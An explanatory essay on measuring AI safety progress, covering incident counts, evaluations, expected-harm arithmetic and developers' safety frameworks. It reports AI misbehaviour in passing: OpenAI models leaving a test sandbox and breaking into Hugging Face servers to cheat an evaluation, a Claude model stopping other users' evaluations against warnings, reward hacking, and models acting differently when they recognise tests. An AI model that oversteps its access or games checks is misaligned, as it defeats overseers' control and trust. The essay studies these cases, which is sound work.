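# Is AI Safety Improving Worldwide? Indicators, Measurement Problems and How to Judge Progress

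## The question and the kinds of evidence

AI safety means both the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm and the result of that work, AI systems that are unlikely to hurt anybody. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in roughly those terms and counts both misuse and malfunctions as sources of harm. The report is the closest thing to an official summary of the science. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel.

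The word "unlikely" makes the definition hard to apply, because nobody can observe a likelihood directly. Governments, companies and researchers use documents, test scores, accidents and laws to infer whether harm is becoming more or less likely. People disagree about whether AI is getting safer partly because they look at different evidence.

They may also have different harms in mind. Four matter here. The first is misuse, where a person sets out to do damage and a model helps; criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use AI in their cyber operations, Bengio and colleagues write. Then there are models that act against instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left the isolated environment in which the company was testing them and had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had told them to do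 so. They were trying to cheat on an evaluation, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Harm to users is more ordinary and more intimate: OpenAI and Google face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves in the period before their suicides. Wider social damage needs no single failure at all. It comes from millions of people using systems that work as intended, for instance if employers stop hiring beginners. (The early evidence on this is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.)

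In a given year, AI may get safer with respect to one of these harms but not another. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes recent studies in which training that improved one property, such as safety, privacy or fairness, consistently made others worse.

### Who does what

Most comparisons concern developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has experts grade companies on safety, provides a convenient list of nine. Five belong to American groups (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and one, Mistral, is European. The list leaves out other companies that release capable models, among them Moonshot in China and the chip maker Nvidia.

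Governments write the laws, and they sometimes decide who may use a model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what the model could do. Several governments, including the United Kingdom's, also run AI security institutes, which are public bodies that test frontier models. Stanford HAI notes that such institutes have spread to more countries.

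Independent evaluators test models without belonging to a developer or a government. They matter because most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, as iAfrica reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The article describes a tracker that the startup Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. Independence is a matter of degree. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it scores.

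### Six terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was one in late 2026, and *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi, calls it the latest. Because the definition is relative, different models meet it over time. The frontier models of 2026 are much stronger than those of 2024, so the same failure rate in both groups would not mean the same level of danger.

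A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as it stood at the end of 2025, required the company to put security controls and safeguards in place if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The level of capability that triggers such a requirement is called a *capability threshold*.

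A *safety evaluation* tests whether a model has reached a threshold, or how it behaves when it could do harm. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, testers hide malicious instructions in material the model has to process, make up to 15 attempts, and record how often the model follows them. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%.

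A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from doing harm or people from using it for harm. The filters on xAI's chatbot Grok are one example. In July 2025, shortly after an update that relaxed them, users shared examples of Grok producing antisemitic language and praise for Hitler.

An *incident* is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system contributed to actual harm. In March 2025, for example, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke publicly about fraudsters who had used AI-generated videos of him to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in touch with him. Some of the fans sent money. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, counts both as incidents. The definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires harm, but the harm can range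 from injury to breaches of intellectual property law, so a death and a copyright violation each count as one incident.

An *indicator* is observable evidence about safety. Practice indicators concern what developers do, such as the number of companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which was 12. Outcome indicators concern what happened, such as the number of incidents in a year.

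### Five kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | How often | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices and policies | Developers, who publish the documents; nonprofits that collect and grade them | Whenever a developer revises a document; some grades appear twice a year | Whether a developer will keep to a policy that has become expensive, or whether the practice prevents harm |
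| Test results | Developers, AI security institutes, independent evaluators | Mostly around the release of a model | How the model behaves outside the test, and any harm for which nobody wrote a test |
| Incidents and near misses | Editors of databases, automated news monitors, developers who disclose their own failures | Continuously, with monthly or yearly totals | Events that nobody noticed or reported, and how much use lay behind each event |
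| Laws and institutions | Legislatures, regulators, international bodies | Irregularly; a major law usually takes years | Whether anyone enforces the law, and whether obeying it makes models safer |
| Expert judgement | Panels and surveys | From twice a year to once in five years | Whatever is missing from the evidence that the experts had |

Evidence about practices depends on what companies choose to disclose, and they have commercial reasons to withhold a lot. The Future of Life Institute surveyed nine developers, and four did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Even full disclosure would not show whether the practices reduce risk, because a careful process can still fail to do so and there is little evidence so far on how well these practices work.

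Test results are more direct evidence, since they record what a model did. But the setting is artificial, and performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". Tests often overstate what a system can do in practical work, because real tasks are messier. They can also understate danger, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and may behave differently in the two. As a result, nobody knows whether to adjust the results up or down. A test that finds no flaws is also weak evidence of safety, because testers with little time or limited access to a model often miss flaws.

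Counts of AI incidents differ widely by source. The AI Incident Database, where human editors check each entry, recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports automatically in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Both counts are rising, but a gap this large must come mostly from the difference in method. Neither method catches harm that no journalist wrote about.

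Laws take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, so the laws in force may address last year's models. Laws have a second use as evidence, because some require developers to hand over information that would otherwise stay private.

Expert judgement has the widest reach, because a panel can weigh all the evidence together. The International AI Safety Report has appeared in two successive years, Stanford's AI100 panel reports every five years, most recently on 10 November 2026, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has issued a *Preliminary Report*. Who counts as an expert also matters. According to Pew Research Center polling cited by Infobae, 56% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. The experts may know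 more, but they may also have entered the field because they were hopeful about it. The International AI Safety Report's contributors disagree about whether present safeguards will prove adequate, which is the most important question here.

Another reason for caution about panels is that experts read the same frameworks, test scores and incident counts as everyone else. If a panel concludes that risk is rising because incidents are rising, an observer who treats its conclusion and the incident count as separate evidence counts the same information twice.

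### How an indicator goes wrong

Suppose that an indicator moves. Before anyone reads the movement as a change in safety, three other explanations need ruling out.

An indicator may measure something other than safety. For example, a count of incidents from news reports will rise if journalists take more interest in AI, even if the number of harmful events stays the same.

An indicator's meaning may also change over time while its name stays the same. Vectara keeps a leaderboard of how often models insert false statements when they summarise news articles. The top models had rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in one year and 1.8% to 5.4% in the next, but according to Stanford HAI the two lists contain different models, so the increase does not by itself mean that models became less truthful.

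The last explanation is that people have begun to aim at the indicator itself. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

Suppose there are ten AI developers, four of them careful. At first, publishing a safety framework is a chore that brings no reward, so only the four careful developers and one careless one do it. An observer who sees a framework can be 80% confident that a careful developer wrote it. Then customers and ministers start asking for frameworks, and all ten developers publish one. The number of frameworks has doubled from five to ten, but there are still only four careful developers, so the observer can now be only 40% confident.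 The indicator no longer separates careful developers from careless ones, even though nobody has lied or become more careless.

Models can also game an indicator through reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan found reward hacking rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Targets can still be useful. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that public scores will start a "race to the top", and he could be right where the easiest way to improve a score is to make the model safer. That is more plausible when the score measures resistance to hidden instructions than when it measures whether a developer has published a document. A developer can write a document in a week, but to improve resistance it has to change how the model behaves, unless it trains narrowly for the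 test.

### How the evidence came to exist

Most of these indicators are only a few years old, so a claimed trend is often based on two or three measurements. The main dates follow.

- November 2023: governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They declared that particular risks arise at the frontier of AI, and they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report.
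- May 2024: at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. In December, 17 Chinese companies made pledges of their own through an industry alliance.
- January 2025: the first International AI Safety Report appeared. The second followed on 3 February 2026, the date in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).
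- 2025 and 2026: the first legal duties on frontier developers took effect, under the European Union's AI Act in 2025 and under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2026. Both require developers to share information about risks in some cases.

In 2024, developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, so publication was some evidence, though weak, of their attitude to safety. Where the law now requires publication, it is evidence that a developer obeys the law, and observers who want to know the developer's attitude have to look at what the framework commits it to.

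## What it means for AI safety to improve

"AI safety is improving" can mean four different things, and an indicator is evidence for a particular one. One can be true while another is false, so two people who disagree about whether AI safety is improving may each be right about a different claim.

### Four claims

The most modest claim is that *each use is less likely to go wrong*. This means that, for a given kind of use and a given definition of failure, the probability of failure per use is lower than it was at an earlier date. For example, a chatbot asked about a medicine might be less likely than before to give an answer that would hurt someone who followed it.

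Overall failure rates can be compared over time only if the mix of uses stays the same. Suppose people ask a model 100 routine questions, where it fails 1% of the time, and 100 difficult ones, where it fails 10% of the time. That makes 11 failures in 200 uses, or 5.5%. A year later, the failure rates have risen to 2% and 12%, but people now ask 900 routine questions and 100 difficult ones. The overall rate has fallen to 30 in 1,000, or 3%, even though the model has become worse at both kinds of question.

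The claim that AI safety is improving may instead mean that *total expected harm is falling*. Expected harm is the average of the amounts of harm that might occur in a period, weighted by their probabilities. The total covers all uses of AI by everyone, and it is falling if it is lower this year than in an earlier year.

Neither claim refers to how much protection a model needs. The *safety margin* does:

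safety margin = protection in place − protection that current capability requires

The safety margin is the amount by which protection exceeds the need for it, so it is negative when protection falls short. *The safety margin is widening* if protection grows by more than the need does. If the need grows by more, the margin shrinks even though protection has improved. A widening margin may also still be negative.

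Finally, the claim may be that *the worst plausible outcome is less likely*. More exactly, the probability that AI causes at least a certain level of harm, say a million deaths, within a certain period, say ten years, is lower than it was. The level of harm has to be the same in both estimates. Otherwise a worse but rarer catastrophe could become plausible and replace the old worst case, and the worst case would seem to have become less likely.

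### The arithmetic of expected harm

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. To get from the risk of a single use to a total, multiply by the number of uses:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × severity of a failure

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
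| Number of uses | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Chance of failure per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | × 1/5 |
| Expected number of failures | 100 | 60 | × 0.6 |
| Severity of a failure | $1,000 | $4,000 | × 4 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $240,000 | × 2.4 |

Expected harm is 2.4 times as high, even though each use is five times less likely to fail and the number of failures falls. An observer who tracked the failure rate or counted incidents would conclude that safety was improving.

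If the number of uses changes by a factor *n*, the failure rate by a factor *f* and severity by a factor *s*, expected harm changes by *n* × *f* × *s*. It falls only if that product is below 1, so *f* has to be smaller than 1/(*n* × *s*). In the table, *n* × *s* is 12, so the failure rate would have to fall to less than a twelfth of its original level. If uses and severity keep growing, the failure rate has to keep falling. For example, if uses double and severity rises by half each year, the failure rate has to fall by more than two thirds each year. A single breakthrough that prevented 90% of failures would offset about two years of such growth.

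The three factors also influence one another. People give more work, and more important work, to a system that rarely fails, so a lower failure rate can raise both the number of uses and the severity of a failure. Severity also rises as models gain skills and access. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives a small example from a model that Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation running on a server. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model also stopped every other user's similar evaluations, which a chatbot that could only write text could not have done.

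The formula leaves out some important things, including whether failures are correlated. Suppose a million people each use a model once and a failure costs $1,000. If every use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, expected harm is $1,000, and the chance of losing $10,000 or more is about one in nine million. Now suppose all the users depend on one component, which has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking and making every use fail. Expected harm is still $1,000, but there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion. AI is closer to the second situation than most technologies are, because many products run on the same few models.

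The formula also treats ten repairable losses of $1 billion as equal to one permanent loss of $10 billion. After a repairable failure, the developer can fix the model and the victims can recover, but some harms allow neither. Even a repairable flaw can become permanent if the developer can no longer reach the model. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The formula cannot count harms that involve no failure, such as the loss of entry-level jobs.

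### What the published verdicts claim

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient". "Improving" refers to protection. They judge that systems are becoming more reliable, secure and trustworthy overall, and find that models have become harder to trick into giving harmful answers, although users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. These findings support the claim that each use is less likely to go wrong than before.

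"Insufficient" means that the safety margin is negative, but the three words leave open whether it is shrinking. Press coverage could easily lose this distinction. In *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online kept only "insufficient" in the headline and wrote that safety practices "cannot keep up" with capabilities, which is a claim about the direction of the margin. The article later mentions that technical safeguards are improving. Bengio came closer to that claim in his office's February 2026 press release, where he said that the gap between the pace of technology and the ability to implement effective safeguards "remains a critical challenge".

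In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. If that is right, the safety margin is shrinking.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak drew the trends separately in a March 2026 essay, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. The graphs show his intuitions, not data. In his view, capability is growing exponentially, and perhaps faster now that AI helps to develop AI. Alignment, which means that a model does what people intend, is also improving, and more capable models do better on several measures of it. But he believes the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes, so the safety margin is shrinking even though models behave better. The remaining problems he lists include dishonesty, reward hacking and weak resistance to deliberate attacks.

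Barak's other two trends concern oversight and society. He thinks models have arguably become too advanced for people to supervise reliably at scale, yet alignment has kept improving. One reason is that models show little sign of scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of them, so developers can use models to monitor other models. He calls this perhaps the most important good news so far. It might not last, and because models can already tell a good deal about their situation, researchers would find it hard even to measure their alignment if they began to scheme.

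The worst news, according to Barak, is that society is not ready for biological and cyber threats or for economic disruption, and shows no sign of getting ready. Readiness affects the severity term in the formula, since the same cyberattack does less damage to a hospital that has backups. Barak considers this lack of readiness perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but he does not think a pause is feasible and is not confident that governments would use the time well.

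Anthropic wrote in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, and that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to serious harm later, for instance by tampering with safety research. To assess it, Anthropic estimates how likely the model is to attempt such an act and how likely the attempt is to get past monitoring and security. Better alignment makes an attempt less likely, but greater skill in software engineering and cybersecurity makes an attempt more likely to succeed. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, also rated alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

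Newer models are not always better aligned, even by Anthropic's own account. The company found that Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview in its tests. In September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures from "very low" to "low". It did so because it had become less certain after it emerged how models had behaved in some cybersecurity evaluations, so the change does not measure how much more dangerous the new models are. All of these are also Anthropic's judgements of products it sells.

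Other critics look at what developers promise. The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 suggests that the voluntary safety system has begun to erode, according to Axios. Its reviewers accused developers of "moving the goalposts" because four of them had weakened or dropped pledges to pause at dangerous levels of capability. This matters for the safety margin, because the pledges concern protection against more dangerous future models, but it has little to do with how often today's chatbots fail. On the worst plausible outcome, the reviewers judged that current measures could not stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that the reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, which is a reason to treat the grades with some caution. The finding about pledges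 is less affected, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

A last group doubts that anyone can judge harm. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), argue that for many emerging AI risks nobody can estimate likelihood and severity with confidence. The historical evidence is thin, models change quickly, and the evaluation gap limits what tests can show. In their example, we may know that a model can help with certain tasks in a cyberattack without knowing how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become across the economy.

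The table sets out these positions. A dash means that the source gives no clear verdict on the claim.

| Source | Is each use less likely to go wrong? | Is total expected harm falling? | Is the safety margin widening? | Is the worst plausible outcome less likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes, on the whole | – | Margin is negative; direction unclear | Hard to predict |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | – | – | No | – |
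| Barak, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* | Yes | – | No | – |
| Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | Yes, for alignment | – | – | No, though the risk is very low |
| Future of Life Institute's reviewers, as reported by Axios | – | – | No, since pledges are weaker | Current measures are inadequate |
| Régis and colleagues, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* | – | Nobody can estimate it with confidence | – | Nobody can estimate it with confidence |

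Most of these verdicts are compatible. Bengio and colleagues, Barak and Anthropic believe that models are failing less often per use, while the UN panel and Barak believe that the safety margin is shrinking. Both can be true while developers weaken their pledges. Nobody in the table estimates total expected harm, which is probably what most people want to know when they ask whether AI is getting safer.

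Some of these views do conflict. Régis and colleagues hold that likelihoods can't be estimated with confidence. If they are right, Anthropic's "very low" is only an informed opinion, and Anthropic's revision five months later gives their view some support. Barak disagrees with an argument some people might make, that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research, in which case the margin could soon widen. He expects the research to take many rounds of experiments, and in the meantime companies will keep deploying AI where more is at stake.

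### Two hard cases

Suppose a new model refuses more harmful requests than the old one but can do more damage when it complies. The old model complied with 10 in every 100 harmful requests, and the new one complies with 2. If the new model does ten times as much damage each time it complies, expected harm per 100 harmful requests still doubles, from 10 units to 20.

The improvement is also smaller against an attacker who keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one answer from the old model and a 64% chance from the new one.

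The change may only increase the risk of the worst plausible outcome. If the old model could not provide enough information to help anyone build a biological weapon, how often it complied did not matter for that risk. If the new model can, a 2% failure rate creates a new danger. The safety margin has probably shrunk as well, because the new model needs a great deal of protection against this danger and the old one needed none.

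Anthropic explained Mythos Preview in much the same way, using a comparison that appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, experienced mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because clients will follow the expert where they would never follow the beginner. Anthropic also reduced the number of uses by giving the model only to selected customers, and it cites this restriction as one reason outside use adds little to the risk.

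Suppose that one developer stops training more capable models while its rivals continue. The pause itself does not change how likely its existing model is to fail in each use. The developer's safety margin widens if it uses the time to improve its safeguards, because the protection its models require does not increase. Total expected harm may not fall, since customers can move to a less careful rival.

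How much a pause reduces the risk of the worst plausible outcome depends a lot on which developer pauses. Imagine three developers whose models have independent yearly chances of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of causing a catastrophe. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.6%. If the most careful developer pauses and its risk drops to zero, the total is still 1.5%. If the least careful one pauses instead, the total falls to 0.6%. Unfortunately, the careful developer is more likely to pause. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

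The paused developer could truthfully report that its own safety had improved, even if the world had become no safer. Anyone who claims that safety is improving has to specify whether they mean a model, a developer or the world.

### Should safety be judged against capability?

Progress in AI safety should be judged by the safety margin, which is the gap between the protection a model has and the protection it needs. A more capable model can do more damage when it fails, so protection that was adequate for a weaker model may be inadequate for a stronger one. Because developers keep releasing stronger models, better protection alone does not show that anyone is safer.

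While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at that level of capability, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". If its models become more capable and its standards stay the same, the company could therefore become less safe.

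The obvious objection is that nobody can measure how much protection a model requires. In mature industries where safety is critical, a system often has to meet a numerical threshold for reliability, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. They add that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. People also disagree about what counts as protection. Mistral, whose models are open-weight, told Axios that businesses can build the safety controls they need into such models and that independent scrutiny is itself a safeguard. Others see this openness as a risk. If the requirement is unknown, a pessimist can always say that the margin is shrinking, and no evidence could prove them wrong. Other people can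 at least check a failure rate, although more capable models may behave better when they recognise a test.

This objection is strong against claims to know the size of the margin, but weaker against claims about whether it is growing or shrinking. Whatever the units, the margin shrinks if a model gains a dangerous ability while its safeguards stay the same, and grows if safeguards improve while capability stays the same. Usually both increase, which makes it hard to tell how the margin has changed.

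Capability thresholds help somewhat in that situation, because a developer states in advance what protection a given ability will require. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. An outsider who knows the threshold and the promised safeguards can check whether those safeguards were in place on the day of release. But the stated requirement may be lower than the true one, and the developer can change it. A developer that lowers the requirement while releasing a stronger model can pass its own check with a smaller safety margin than before.

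## Published safety frameworks and whether companies keep to them

It is easy to check whether a developer has published a safety framework, and much harder to say what the document does for safety. Anyone who treats a framework as evidence that AI is becoming safer relies on four premises:

1. The developer has a framework.
2. The framework demands enough protection.
3. The developer keeps to it.
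4. Keeping to it lowers the risk.

The conclusion depends on all four. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold would be 41%. The evidence is also weaker for the later ones, because documents are easy to count but few people have measured how following one affects risk.

### How many developers have a framework

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by a summit in February 2025, and the number of signatories later grew to 20. By March 2025, at least 11 companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Almost all the growth came before the deadline, and the total was 12 by the end of 2025.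 *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how frameworks change, still counted 12 in September 2026.

That leaves eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese ones, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Mistral is another of the eight. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

The total of 12 is a poor measure of how common frameworks are among frontier developers, because it includes smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only the five American ones have published a framework, according to the institute. The other four, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, all release open-weight models, for which a mistake would be hardest to undo.

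A developer without a public framework may still have internal rules, but outsiders who haven't read them can't check whether the developer follows them. For example, the European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give the regulator a framework, which the public may never see.

### What a framework contains

A framework lists the risks the developer intends to watch for, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and some form of loss of control over AI, and sets a threshold for each. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them.

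To provide the protection required at this threshold, Anthropic plans to run filters that block dangerous content, exempt only trusted users from them, pay outsiders who find weaknesses, and guard against theft of the model.

Finally, a framework should settle who decides. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the decision and can do so without the group's involvement. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

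Thresholds and protections are linked by an "if-then" rule. If a measure of danger reaches a certain level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level. For instance, a developer might decide that once a model can guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure, its filters must block 99% of requests about that procedure. This figure is invented, and real frameworks are seldom so exact. If the developer cannot reach the required level of protection, it should stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

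### Do frameworks demand enough?

The most detailed answer comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Each score could range from 0%, for a subject the framework did not mention, to 100%, for exemplary coverage. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. The criteria carry different weights, but the four areas in the table count equally.

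| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Protection | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

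The other seven companies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 24% (G42, from the United Arab Emirates).

These scores are low against a deliberately high benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They point out that other industries took decades to develop the practices it describes. Developers will find it harder to dismiss the bottom row of the table, which shows that a company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Many of the commitments missing from a typical framework therefore already appear in another company's. However, some of the best passages come from companies well behind the frontier, which may find it easier to make promises because few people press them to deliver.

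Nearly all the frameworks share some gaps. Nine of the 12 scored zero on finding kinds of risk that the company had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's earlier framework provided for a team to look for new categories of risk, but the later version dropped that provision. Every framework scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk the company would accept. The median score for protection against loss of control was 6%, and the companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

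The scores are also a limited basis for ranking companies. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality, so a threshold too high ever to trigger anything could still earn points. They read only the frameworks, so a careful company with a sparse framework scores badly. Their ranking puts Meta a point above Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5% on AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of safety practices. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

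SaferAI's ratings cannot show a trend yet either, because its first round, in 2024, drew on everything the companies had published, including research papers, while this one counts only frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks are more comparable over time. Between December 2025 and July 2026, they rose for Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba Cloud and fell for Google DeepMind and xAI.

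### Why the thresholds are hard to compare

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that two developers could each announce that a new model has crossed no cyber threshold and mean quite different things. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, because version 2.2 of its policy left the level undecided and version 3.0 dropped the category.

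Anthropic nevertheless restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, less than two months after version 3.0 took effect. Someone who read only the framework would not have known about this precaution, so a company's written requirements can understate what it does as well as overstate it.

Anterola and colleagues propose comparing thresholds by converting each into expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate expected harm with and without AI, using a version of the formula given earlier that counts attempted attacks instead of uses, and take the difference. They then multiply by a factor for how widely the developer makes the model available, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less for restricted access, and possibly more for open weights.

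Under the researchers' assumptions about a model as capable as Mythos Preview, restricted access would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year. Neither figure is reliable, because most of the inputs are illustrative guesses and the researchers had to base the calculation on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

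Their simpler proposal, which may be more useful, is to strengthen safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Outsiders could run this test themselves rather than take a developer's word for the result.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to prevent a single lucky run from settling the matter. But with the type of interval they chose, any success at all, even one in ten runs, puts the lower end above zero, so a single lucky run would still be enough. Requiring two or three completions would fix the rule.

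### Are the demands getting weaker?

Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

That figure leaves out the 173 new commitments. If they count as changes, weakenings make up just under half of the total. The table gives the numbers for some of the larger revisions.

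| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Developers have loosened many old promises while adding new ones. Whether the frameworks require less overall depends on which promises matter. Counting the changes can't resolve this, because a count gives the loss of a pledge to pause the same weight as the gain of a duty to publish a report. Some of the losses look important. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The newer text refers only to "historical rates", so it would be much harder to show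 that a model had crossed the threshold.

The counts are approximate. Versions of Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes. Under Zhu's rules, a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened. Leaving out such cases only lowers the 75% to 70%.

### Do companies keep to what they publish?

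There is hardly any record of whether companies keep to their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues say this is because the frameworks are new, little information is public and there are no standard external audits. The best evidence of whether companies keep their promises comes from simpler ones they made earlier.

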